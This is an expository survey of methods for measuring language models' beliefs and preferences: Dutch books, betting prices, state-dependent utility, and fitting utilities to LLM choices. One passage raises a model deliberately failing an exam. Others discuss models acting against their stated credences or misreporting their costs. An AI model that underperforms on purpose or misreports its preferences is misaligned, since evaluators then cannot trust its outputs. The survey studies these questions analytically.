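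With many events it is hard to spot a Dutch book by eye, but a computer can find the best one by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the following version. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The bookmaker chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. The program looks for the stakes that give the largest profit in the worst outcome, with total stakes of at most 1:

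L(p) = max over b, with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the minimum over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

In the rain example, the bookmaker sells the agent half a ticket on rain and half a ticket on no rain, takes in 60p and pays out 50p, so L is 0.10. L is also the smallest distance d such that changing each stated probability by at most d can make the set coherent. Here the nearest coherent set is 0.5 and 0.5, and each stated probability is 0.1 away from it. L is zero if and only if the stated probabilities are coherent.

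### Prices also depend on the value of money

All this assumes that the agent values a ticket at its expected payoff. Most people don't value money that way, because an extra pound matters less to them the more they have. An agent with no other money might have a utility equal to the square root of the money it ends up with. If its credence in rain is q, a ticket on rain has an expected utility of q × √1 + (1 − q) × √0 = q. A sure sum of £x has a utility of √x, so the agent is indifferent between the ticket and the sum when x = q². An experimenter who takes x for the credence will be wrong unless q is 0 or 1.

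| | Weight on rain | Weight on no rain | Price for rain | Price for no rain | Sum of prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent agent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 64p | 4p | 68p |
| Incoherent agent | 0.8 | 0.6 | 64p | 36p | £1 |

The coherent agent looks incoherent because its prices don't add up to £1, while the incoherent agent passes because its prices do. De Finetti's theorem is still true of the prices. But the prices are credences only if money has constant value to the agent, so the test checks the agent's beliefs and its attitude to money together. If the agent fails, either could be at fault, and if it passes, faults in the two may have cancelled out.

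A bookmaker also could not exploit the coherent agent here. If the agent held both tickets, it would be guaranteed £1 and would not swap that for 68p. The price it will accept for one ticket depends on what else it holds, so it is a mistake to add up the prices the agent gave for each ticket alone, as the Dutch book does.

The distortion can be large and can go in either direction. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise in which you own £1, your utility is the logarithm of your wealth, and someone offers you a ticket on rain for 40p. You think rain is as likely as not. Buying has an expected utility of ½ log 1.6 + ½ log 0.6, or about −0.02, and refusing has a utility of log 1 = 0. So you should refuse, although an experimenter would infer that your credence is below 0.4. In another exercise you have £1.50 and need £1.70 for the bus home. It is reasonable to stake everything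 on a coin toss that pays £1.70, and the same experimenter would infer a credence in heads of at least 0.88. (Prices also mislead if the prize is worth more to you in the rain than in the dry.)

With people, small stakes bring the betting price closer to the credence. If the square-root agent had £10,000 in the bank, its price for the rain ticket would be within a hundredth of a penny of 80p, because its utility curve is almost straight over such a small change in wealth. A language model has no bank balance unless the prompt gives it one.

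### Eriksson and Hájek's objections

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that bets cannot define credences. They imagine a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He doesn't care whether he wins or loses a bet, so no price is his fair price. Other people want money, but their prices can differ from their credences because they disapprove of gambling, enjoy it, or want to mislead someone. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat credence as a basic concept instead of defining it by behaviour.

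Offering someone a bet can change the credence it is supposed to measure. You may be nearly certain that you will buy no bets today, but it would be foolish to pay 95p for a ticket that pays out only if you buy none, because buying it makes it worthless. Similarly, if a stranger is keen to sell you a ticket on a horse for 70p, that may lower your confidence that the horse will win. Rabinowicz and Eriksson conclude in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* that your response to a bet depends on the credence you would have if someone offered it to you, which may differ from your current credence.

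Unlike the monk, who has a credence but no price, a language model will usually name a price if asked, because its training rewarded answering. But it owns no money, and it may not care about money or believe that anything is at stake, so there may be no preference behind the price. The price is then best understood as another verbal report, about what a money-seeking agent with a certain probability in mind ought to pay. Such a report can still carry information about the model's credence. The experimenter can also stipulate how the imagined agent values money, which nobody can do with a human subject.

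But giving a betting price takes more steps than stating a probability, and the model can get those steps wrong. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4o for fair betting odds on its own answers to questions about causes. With a short version of the question, it gave odds of 1:1 in 81% of cases. The paper's explanation is that GPT-4o misunderstood betting odds. This is much more plausible than the literal reading, that it had a credence of 0.5 in most of its answers.

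### Bets that disagree with stated confidence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, compared seven models' bets with their confidence. They used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They measured confidence in two ways. One was to ask the model for a written probability. The other was to ask it for "T" or "F" and divide the probability of "T" by the combined probability of the two letters. They then told each model the market's price for the event and asked it to bet from a stake of $100.

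The prompt also specified a utility function. If utility is linear in money, the best bet is the whole $100 on whichever side is underpriced by the agent's credence. If it is logarithmic, the best bet follows the Kelly criterion, a formula that makes the bet larger the further the agent's credence is from the market probability. One question asked whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, and the market probability was 45.4%. An agent with a credence of 55.4% should bet (0.554 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454), or 18.3% of its capital, on Yes.

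The bets matched the models' confidence poorly. Under every combination of utility function and confidence measure, each model bet on the side its confidence favoured at most 79% of the time. In many of these combinations, the GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than betting nothing would have been.

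To check whether the models could do the calculation, Pal and colleagues had them bet on a fair coin when the market probability of heads was 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made exactly the right bet every time, and of the seven models only Gemma ever chose the wrong side. So the stronger models can follow a utility function they are given when the probability is obvious, and neither poor arithmetic nor indifference to money explains their bets on the Metaculus questions.

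It is less clear that the models bet against their beliefs. The betting prompt includes an instruction to form an estimate and compare it with the market's, so the bet reflects a credence formed after seeing the price, and perhaps after some reasoning. This is a practical case of Rabinowicz and Eriksson's problem. For example, a model might answer "F" when limited to one letter, with a confidence of 0.40 in Yes, then reach 0.50 after reasoning and correctly buy Yes at 0.454. By the researchers' measure, it would have bet against its belief.

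The models' bets went the same way under the two utility functions about 85–90% of the time. Pal and colleagues infer that the actions are consistent with one another and inconsistent with the beliefs. But the same pattern would also appear if the models had revised their credence and based both bets on the new one. The models might also have copied the example in the prompt, since the only worked example in the sample Metaculus prompt is a bet on Yes, while the coin prompt has one for each side. The paper describes the market as fair and arbitrage-free, but the sample prompt calls it inefficient, which gives a model much less reason to defer to it. I would want to see the estimate each model formed during the betting conversation before concluding that its actions and beliefs disagree.

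The researchers acknowledge that poor methods of extracting confidence may cause some of the inconsistency. Smolin and Wilder found such mismatches much less often in the most capable models. Weaker models sometimes seemed to express one underlying estimate on different numerical scales, in which case the problem would be in how they reported the estimate.

### Stated probabilities as prices

Most recent studies ask the model for probabilities instead of having it bet. The experimenter treats the probabilities as prices and calculates what an imaginary bookmaker could earn. The model never has to value money, so the square-root problem disappears, and the bookmaker's profit measures only how far the answers are from obeying the probability axioms. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths), an early test of the axioms, found that models' judgements often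 violated them in systematic, human-like ways.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on stock returns. They showed a model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the possible values of the next return into four ranges. The model gave a probability for each of the 14 combinations of these ranges, excluding none and all, in a separate session. In one case it gave 0.4000 to the range just below zero, 0.3833 to the range just above, and 0.8167 to the two together, which is more than their sum of 0.7833. A bookmaker could buy a third of a ticket on each part, sell a third of a ticket on the combination, and make about 1.1p per £1 staked.

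Across 100 such cases, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The profit also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence, so in a typical case at least one of Mistral's 14 probabilities would have to change by about 0.2 to make the set coherent. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. Asking about an event together with its complement also reduced it, but pairing events with weaker logical connections increased it. Irrelevant remarks also increased it, including that the user had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. A remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" had one of the largest effects. This may be because a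 model that shades every answer towards 0.7 will give an event and its complement a total probability above 1. Random sampling was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

These results don't settle whether the models' beliefs are incoherent or their reports are inaccurate. When a model sees all the events together, it may draw on a coherent set of credences, or it may choose later numbers to fit earlier ones. When it sees them separately, it has to make a new estimate from 60 returns each time, and it may have no standing belief that its answers could misreport. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of the responses, which may not correspond to beliefs. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern with questions about politics, economics and other public events. Models were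 incoherent across separate chats, while the stronger ones were mostly coherent within a single dialogue.

One can locate the fault better by keeping the model and the questions the same and changing only how one reads the answer. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In one set of items, a passage entails a statement, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked whether it was the right one and, separately, whether it was not, and checked whether the two probabilities of "yes" added up to 1. They read Qwen3.8-27B's answers both from its first-token probabilities and from probabilities it wrote out. They also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

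| | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 7% |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 1.05 | 12% |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 42% |

Qwen's first token is "no" too often, frequently for both a statement and its negation, while its written probabilities lean slightly towards "yes". One set of credences can't have both biases, so at least one of the readings is distorted, unless the change in answer format also changed what the model believed. An experimenter who had used only first tokens would have judged Qwen more than twice as incoherent as one who had used only written probabilities. Jev has only one reading, but Li and colleagues repeated every question and found its violations about five times as large as random variation would produce. Jev's answers might still be accurate reports of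 incoherent beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* notes that an agent can report such beliefs truthfully.

Pretraining gives a reason to expect token probabilities to depend on wording. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines training data by two writers, one of whom always asserts a certain claim while the other always denies it. Suppose the first wrote 70% of the formal text and 30% of the informal text. A perfect predictor will then give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. A bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true for 30p, sell it for 70p and keep 40p either way. Both numbers are correct forecasts of what the text will say. They conflict only if they are read as credences in the claim, because a question's style is no evidence about its answer. More data of the same kind would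 not remove the conflict.

Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that their answers within one question format were close to coherent. But bets that combined different formats, or a statement and its negation, earned a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

### Changing credences in response to evidence

Bayes' theorem allows another check. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of having a disease, and puts the chance of a certain test result at 90% for people with the disease and 30% for people without it. Once the model learns that the patient has had this result, its credence that the patient has the disease should be 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. If it gives 0.6 instead, its four numbers are inconsistent, but we can't tell from that alone which of them is a bad report.

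Pal and colleagues ran a test like this on 767 medical records. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements, read its probability of diabetes from a forced "T" or "F", then revealed the rest and asked again. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between the second answer and the one Bayes' theorem required was about 0.24 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. By contrast, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger pre-trained models are more consistent. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, despite the extra information, and less well than the value calculated from Bayes' theorem, which counts against the second answers in particular.

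The error can also be in the probabilities used to check a model's direct answer. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen and colleagues multiplied a model's initial probabilities for four hypotheses by its own estimates of how likely the evidence was under each, then measured how far the model's final probabilities were from the result. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the models' probabilistic beliefs about the world are wrong. If so, a model's direct answer can draw on better information than the probabilities it gives for the evidence, and an experimenter who insisted on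 coherence would get a worse forecast.

Filbry and colleagues also tested models on invented proteins, supplying the initial probabilities and the rules for interpreting experiments. Recent reasoning models calculated the correct answers exactly, and when they could run code, they came close even where no formula exists. This is strong evidence that they can apply Bayes' theorem, but weak evidence about their own credences, because the researchers supplied all the probabilities and an ordinary statistics program would also have passed.

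### Coherent answers without an opinion

A perfect score on these tests requires neither knowledge nor sensitivity to evidence. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

A program could ignore the returns, give each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25, and add these up for the combinations. It would be coherent, so no bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit from it. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities (lower is better), would be 3/14, or about 0.214, whatever the stock did. This is because the eight events with probabilities of 0.25 or 0.75 have an average squared error of 0.1875, and the six with a probability of 0.5 have an average of 0.25. The program would be more coherent than all 15 models and more accurate than at least one, since their Brier scores ranged from 0.197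 to 0.216. The more coherent models did tend to be more accurate (the rank correlation was 0.91), but the program shows that coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy.

A model can also pass a consistency test by being extremely confident in nearly every answer. The question "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?" has two steps. If the prompt states that the director is David Fincher, only the second step remains, so the model's confidence should be at least as high. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* tested a Qwen model on questions of this form. Confidence estimated by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed broke this rule on 31% of questions. Confidence stated by the model broke it on only 4.9%, because it was close to 1 for almost every answer. The same extreme confidence made the model fail badly on a second check, which compares incompatible answers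 to one question. It gave several of them near-certainty, so their probabilities added up to far more than 1. The sampling method can't fail this check, since the shares of a set of answers always add up to 1.

Empty answers that pass the test are an even bigger problem when coherence is the goal of training. Dragonevskiy trained a model to avoid guaranteed losses on statements and their negations, and cut the losses by a factor of about a hundred. But in half the runs the model settled into uninformative answers. Answering 0.5 to everything, for example, would satisfy any test that compares a statement with its negation. Adding a reward for calibration fixed this without reducing accuracy on the task. At 7 billion parameters, however, near-zero incoherence still came with near-maximal confidence on most items, and Dragonevskiy attributes part of the apparent coherence to that confidence.

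## Why the same choices fit many pairs of beliefs and utilities

An agent's betting prices can obey every probability axiom and still be quite different from its credences. Suppose an agent betting on behalf of a famine-relief charity is indifferent between a ticket that pays the charity $1 if there is a famine next year and one that pays $1 if there isn't. If the agent values the dollar equally in both cases, its credence in a famine is 0.5, but if it values the dollar four times as much in a famine, because the money does more good then, its credence is only 0.2.

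| | No famine | Famine |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 1: utility of a dollar | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 1: credence × utility | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2: credence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2: utility of a dollar | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Agent 2: credence × utility | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent's choice of bets depends only on the products of its probabilities and utilities. For example, a bet that wins $3 if there is no famine and loses $2 if there is one has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 for Agent 1, and 0.8 × 0.625 × 3 − 0.2 × 2.5 × 2 = 0.5 for Agent 2. Their expected utilities also match for every other bet, so the two agents always choose alike. Both would pay 50 cents for either ticket, and no bookmaker could make a Dutch book against either of them.

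Philosophers and economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general formula. Let p(s) be the agent's credence in state s, and let u(x) be the utility of a prize x, the same in every state. Now choose any other probabilities q(s), as long as p and q both give every state some chance, and define a new utility for each state:

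u_s(x) = (p(s) / q(s)) × u(x)

If an act f yields the prize f(s) in state s, its expected utility under the new description is

Σ q(s) × u_s(f(s)) = Σ q(s) × (p(s) / q(s)) × u(f(s)) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

The q's cancel, so every act keeps its old expected utility. In the table, 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. An observer could just as well have given Agent 1 a credence of 0.01 or 0.99 in a famine and adjusted the utilities to match.

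Savage's theorem seemed to yield a single probability function, but only on the assumption that utility does not depend on the state. His axioms rule out some violations of this assumption, such as preferring $2 to $1 in one state and $1 to $2 in another. They do not rule out Agent 2, which prefers more money to less whether or not there is a famine. But how much it cares about the money differs between the two states, and Baccelli stresses that no choice among bets can reveal this difference.

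Assuming that money has constant value doesn't settle the agent's credence either, because the result depends on the currency. The following example fills in one that Baccelli adapts from Schervish and colleagues. A dollar will be worth one euro if a certain candidate wins an election and half a euro if she loses. An agent is indifferent between receiving $1 if she wins and $1 if she loses. An experimenter who pays in dollars, and assumes that a dollar has the same value to the agent whether she wins or loses, infers a credence of 1/2 that she will win. Another experimenter pays in euros and makes the same assumption about euros. Since €1 will be worth $2 if she loses, the agent values €1 in that case twice as much as €1 if she wins, so this experimenter infers a credence of 1/3. Both accounts fit the agent's choices perfectly, but at most one of them can be right about its credence.

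### Credences that break the axioms

Agents 1 and 2 both have credences that obey the probability axioms, but coherent choices don't show that an agent's credences do. Zynda (2000) points out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the same preferences also fit credences that violate the axioms, unless one assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

An agent that maximises expected utility with a credence of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain can also be described as having a credence of 0.25 in each and weighting each outcome by the square root of its credence. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so the weights and the choices stay the same. But the credences in the second description add up to 0.5, which violates the probability axioms. The same method works with any invertible transformation g of the original credences p. If b(s) = g(p(s)), the agent chooses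 the act f with the highest value of Σ g⁻¹(b(s)) × u(f(s)).

A representation theorem shows that we *can* describe an agent as having coherent credences and maximising expected utility. To conclude that the agent *has* those credences, we need a reason to prefer this description to the one with square roots, which the theorem doesn't provide. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg note that philosophers have used these theorems for two purposes: to define credences and utilities, and to justify the rules that credences should obey the probability axioms and agents should maximise expected utility. They argue that the theorems can't serve either purpose.

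One objection is that the square-root agent is just the original agent described in different notation, as 50°F and 10°C are the same temperature. Elliott, in *Realism and representations in decision theory*, takes this to be the question that people who think credences are real have to answer, because otherwise it is unclear what the usual description commits them to. The question also matters in practice for language models. If a model states 0.25 for rain and 0.25 for no rain, but decides as if each were an even chance, it may have incoherent beliefs or it may be using an unusual scale, and its choices alone can't show which. To treat the numbers as more than notation, we have to say what they should predict besides choices, such as the model's reports or its internal states.

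### Goals and ways of planning

So far the agents have chosen well given their beliefs and utilities. If an agent may also plan badly, even more pairs of beliefs and utilities can fit the same choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) wrote about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies equally to people who watch AI systems.

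They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R measures how good each action is in each situation. The planner p turns R into a policy π = p(R), which specifies what the agent does in each situation. An observer sees at most the policy and has to infer both parts from it.

Imagine a chess player who plays well but blunders when she is short of time. All of these descriptions predict every move she makes:

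| How she plans | What she values |
|---|---|
| Looks for winning moves, carelessly when short of time | Winning |
| Looks for moves that would serve the opposite of her values, carelessly when short of time | Losing |
| Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move she in fact plays in each position, 0 for any other |
| Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the move she in fact plays in each position, 0 for any other |
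| Plays a fixed move in each position, whatever the rewards | Nothing |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. Observing more behavior doesn't help, because all the pairs of planner and reward that fit the policy predict the same actions in every situation, including those the agent has never faced. The same problem arises when a language model fails an exam, since it may be trying to pass but lack the ability, or may be failing on purpose.

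Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't single out the first description of the chess player, although most people would say it is obviously the simplest. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a few lines to the shortest program that generates the player's moves turns it into any of the last three descriptions, for example "give 1 to whatever this program outputs". The description in which she wants to lose is about as simple as the first, since code that looks for the lowest score is no longer than code that looks for the highest.

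The natural description may be longer than it looks, because it has to distinguish her mistakes from her preferences in every position. A description of people in general would need to cover hundreds of biases. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affect how much that person will pay for things, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include the size of the effect in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, but do not prove, that any reasonable description of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones.

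Critics of this conjecture point out that a very long description can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If the chess player's brain really searches for winning moves and gets careless under pressure, the shortest program for her moves may do the same. The last three descriptions would contain that program plus a few lines, so they would be slightly longer. Critics also think the argument proves too much. One can describe the history of the universe by starting with a void and adding a "law" that lists everything that happens next, but nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

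Defenders reply that physicists are mainly trying to predict events, whereas someone who can predict all of the player's moves still has to decide which were mistakes. This reply is only partly convincing, because physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, which requires separating laws from starting points. The criticisms weaken the case that simplicity favours the last three rows of the table. They don't affect the second row, because its complexity matches that of the first whether or not the conjecture is true.

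One could rule out the second row by assuming that agents are usually fairly good at getting what they value, but no amount of behaviour could establish that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and hope that a few of them will be enough. These assumptions can also mislead. For example, this one would imply that a beginner who loses every game wants to lose.

An agent's irrationality can help an observer infer what it wants, if the observer knows *how* the agent is irrational. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated grid with a hole, a large reward and a small one. A rational agent always goes round the hole to the large reward, so its path reveals little about the small reward. A short-sighted agent heads for the small reward whenever that reward is worth anything. An observer who knows the agent is short-sighted can therefore learn more from its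 path.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The third description of the chess player works for any agent. If utility can depend on the whole context, we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does in that context and 0 to everything else. The agent then maximises utility perfectly. This is true even of a language model with random weights, run at a temperature near zero.

Utilities can also be found for a model that answers at random. If we define the utility of each answer, in each context, as the logarithm of its probability, then a softmax of these utilities at temperature 1 gives exp(log P) / Σ exp(log P). This equals P, so the utilities reproduce the model's behaviour exactly. If a researcher places no limits on what utility can depend on, the claim that a model maximises utility, with or without noise, is true whatever the model does.

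To test whether a model's preferences are consistent, the researcher has to restrict what counts as a difference between outcomes. Suppose a model always chooses the option labeled A. If the label may affect utility, the model has a consistent preference for that label. If only the outcomes may matter, its preferences are inconsistent, because swapping the labels reverses its choice between the same two outcomes. Most people would accept that restriction, but other restrictions are less clear. A model might choose to donate to a hospital when the alternative is a school, but not when the alternative is a larger donation to the same hospital. Ruling out any dependence on the alternatives would make some sensible choices look incoherent, but allowing all such dependence would make Maurice's circular preferences among holidays count as consistent.

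### Adding evidence and assumptions

With a familiar animal we usually take one half of the problem as solved. If a dog eyes some unattended food, we assume that it wants the food and use its behaviour to work out what it believes. Smith and colleagues point out that with language models we are often unsure of the goals and the beliefs at once. A researcher who wants to separate them has to add something to the choices, and each addition comes with an assumption of its own:

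| What the researcher adds | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|
| A separate report of the agent's credence | The agent acts on the credence that it reports |
| A restriction on what utility may depend on | The agent cares about nothing beyond the permitted factors |
| A chance for the agent to influence the state | The agent knows what influence it has, and the researcher knows what using it costs the agent |
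| Evidence about the agent's internal workings | The researcher has correctly identified which parts do what, and the agent uses them |

Economists have been particularly interested in cases where the agent can influence the state. Bets alone don't reveal how bad the charity's agent thinks a famine would be, because that affects the expected utility of every bet equally. But if the agent could spend money on irrigation to make a famine less likely, the amount it spent would depend on how much worse it thought a famine would be than no famine. Baccelli disputes what he reports is a common view, that choices can identify credences only when the agent can influence the state. He argues that certain agents who do not maximise expected utility reveal more about their credences than agents who do.

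Even a researcher who knows an agent's utilities exactly may be unable to work out its beliefs from its choices. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to recover. They assume that it chooses optimally and that its beliefs about the effects of each treatment on ordinary patients are correct. Of these patients, 60% recover on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0. Suppose the AI must now treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit all the earlier data equally well. Under the first, 80% of the new patients would recover on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0. Under the second, 40% would recover on treatment 1 and 80% on treatment 0. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it holds, or which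 treatment it would now choose.

Behaviour still provides some evidence. Bellot and colleagues derive limits on what an agent of this kind could believe, and in some new situations the limits are tight enough to rule out certain decisions. But the limits depend on the assumptions that the agent acts optimally and has correct beliefs about the familiar setting, and a researcher would have to defend both assumptions for a real language model.

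Looking inside an agent can distinguish between descriptions that fit all its possible behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing as if he holds that pair. She calls his bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. Her goals in the two cases are exact opposites, and so are her estimates of who will win. But if Alice were a program, we could inspect it to see whether it calculates its chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when that chance is above or below one half.

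That works only if a variable called "P_win" represents the chance of winning. The variables in a neural network have no names, so researchers have to work out what they represent. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, attempted this with GPT-OSS-20B, which had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They trained probes on the model's internal activations to read its position and whether it had the key and had opened the door. They then fitted a value to each state so that the model's moves would tend to lead to states of higher value. They used both estimates to calculate how much value each move lost compared with the best move given the model's apparent beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when they forced the model to answer at once, and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

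This suggests that reasoning helps the model act on what it believes, but the evidence is weak. The fitted values predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. A large loss may therefore mean that the values are wrong. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so some of the change may come from the fitting. Editing the activations during reasoning gave them only limited control over the model's moves, so it is doubtful that the model uses the information in the form the probes read.

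### Fitting costs to medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, combine a separate report of credence with a tight restriction on utility. They tested four models on diagnoses of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. In one context they asked for the probability p that the patient had the condition. In another they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision. They assumed that only three costs matter: a false positive (c_FP), a false negative (c_FN) and a deferral (c_defer). The expected costs are then:

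Diagnose: (1 − p) × c_FP

Rule out: p × c_FN

Defer: c_defer

The researchers fitted the costs with a random utility model, which adds noise to the cost of each option and assumes that the language model picks the option with the lowest noisy cost. Multiplying the costs and the size of the noise by the same number would not change the predicted choices, so they fixed the size of the noise and interpreted only the ratios between the costs.

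The choice between diagnosing and ruling out depends on how p × c_FN compares with (1 − p) × c_FP, so credences and costs again appear only as products. Suppose, leaving deferral aside, that a model starts to diagnose the condition once its stated probability reaches 0.2. Then 0.2 × c_FN = 0.8 × c_FP, so the model apparently treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. But if it states 0.2 while acting on a credence of 0.5, it treats the two errors as equally bad. Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability because, as they acknowledge, the same choice fits different costs under different beliefs.

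They then counted how often each model made the decision that its probabilities and costs implied:

| | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

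The models' decisions could have matched the predictions from fitted costs much less closely, so the data test whether something like a stable trade-off guides those decisions. The test is stronger when the decisions are more varied. In some settings the models deferred almost every time. A fitted deferral cost near zero predicts that behaviour well, but so does assuming that the model always defers.

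All four models described their own costs badly, often exaggerating how much worse a false negative was than a false positive. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. It also assumes that the models acted on the probabilities they stated. If a model says that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but its decisions imply a ratio of four, it may have misreported its costs, or it may have reported them correctly and acted on a credence of about 0.09 whenever it stated 0.2.

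Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the stated probabilities would change their results. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports per case changed it by less than 2%. A different prompt for the probability, which included explicit costs, also gave similar results. So chance errors in the reports aren't a serious worry. But a model that consistently acts on a lower credence than it states would pass all these checks, even though the fitted costs would be wrong each time.

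The researchers also tried to change the models' decisions. When they told a model which costs to use, the fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but they often stopped short or went too far, and sometimes moved the wrong way. To see whether the fitted costs could predict the benefit, Yamin and colleagues calculated how much better the decisions would become if the model adopted the new costs and kept its beliefs. Across the settings, the predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. That is real, if moderate, support for treating beliefs and costs as separate parts. (The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs fitted to the new decisions, but by then they had seen the decisions they were predicting.)

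The corresponding prediction for beliefs failed. Yamin and colleagues put the correct probability in the prompt and compared the actual improvements with those they had predicted by changing the beliefs and keeping the costs fixed. The correlation was −0.26. When they refitted the costs to the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75. The models also deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The researchers conclude that a prompt aimed at a model's beliefs can also change its effective preferences.

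Their results allow another explanation. The fitted costs also changed substantially when the prompt contained the model's *own* stated probability. If the model had already been using that number to make its decisions, repeating it should have made no difference. Perhaps seeing a number made the model less willing to defer. Or perhaps the model had been acting on some other credence, or on none, and began to use the stated one only when it appeared in the prompt. In that case the original costs were not the model's, because the researchers had calculated them from the wrong beliefs.

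## Utilities fitted to a model's pairwise choices

Yamin and colleagues described each model's medical decisions with only three costs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to 500 outcomes at once for 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models. They concluded that large models have coherent value systems and that some of the values are alarming, such as valuing human lives differently depending on the country. Much of the later work on models' preferences uses their method or argues against it.

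### From choices to utilities

The outcomes are short sentences. Some are about the recipient of the prompt ("You receive a kayak"), and others are about the world ("An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation"). Each prompt presents two outcomes, labelled A and B, as observations about the state of the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1, then swapped the two outcomes and sampled ten more. If a model picks outcome x over outcome y in 17 of the 20 answers, the frequency for x is 0.85.

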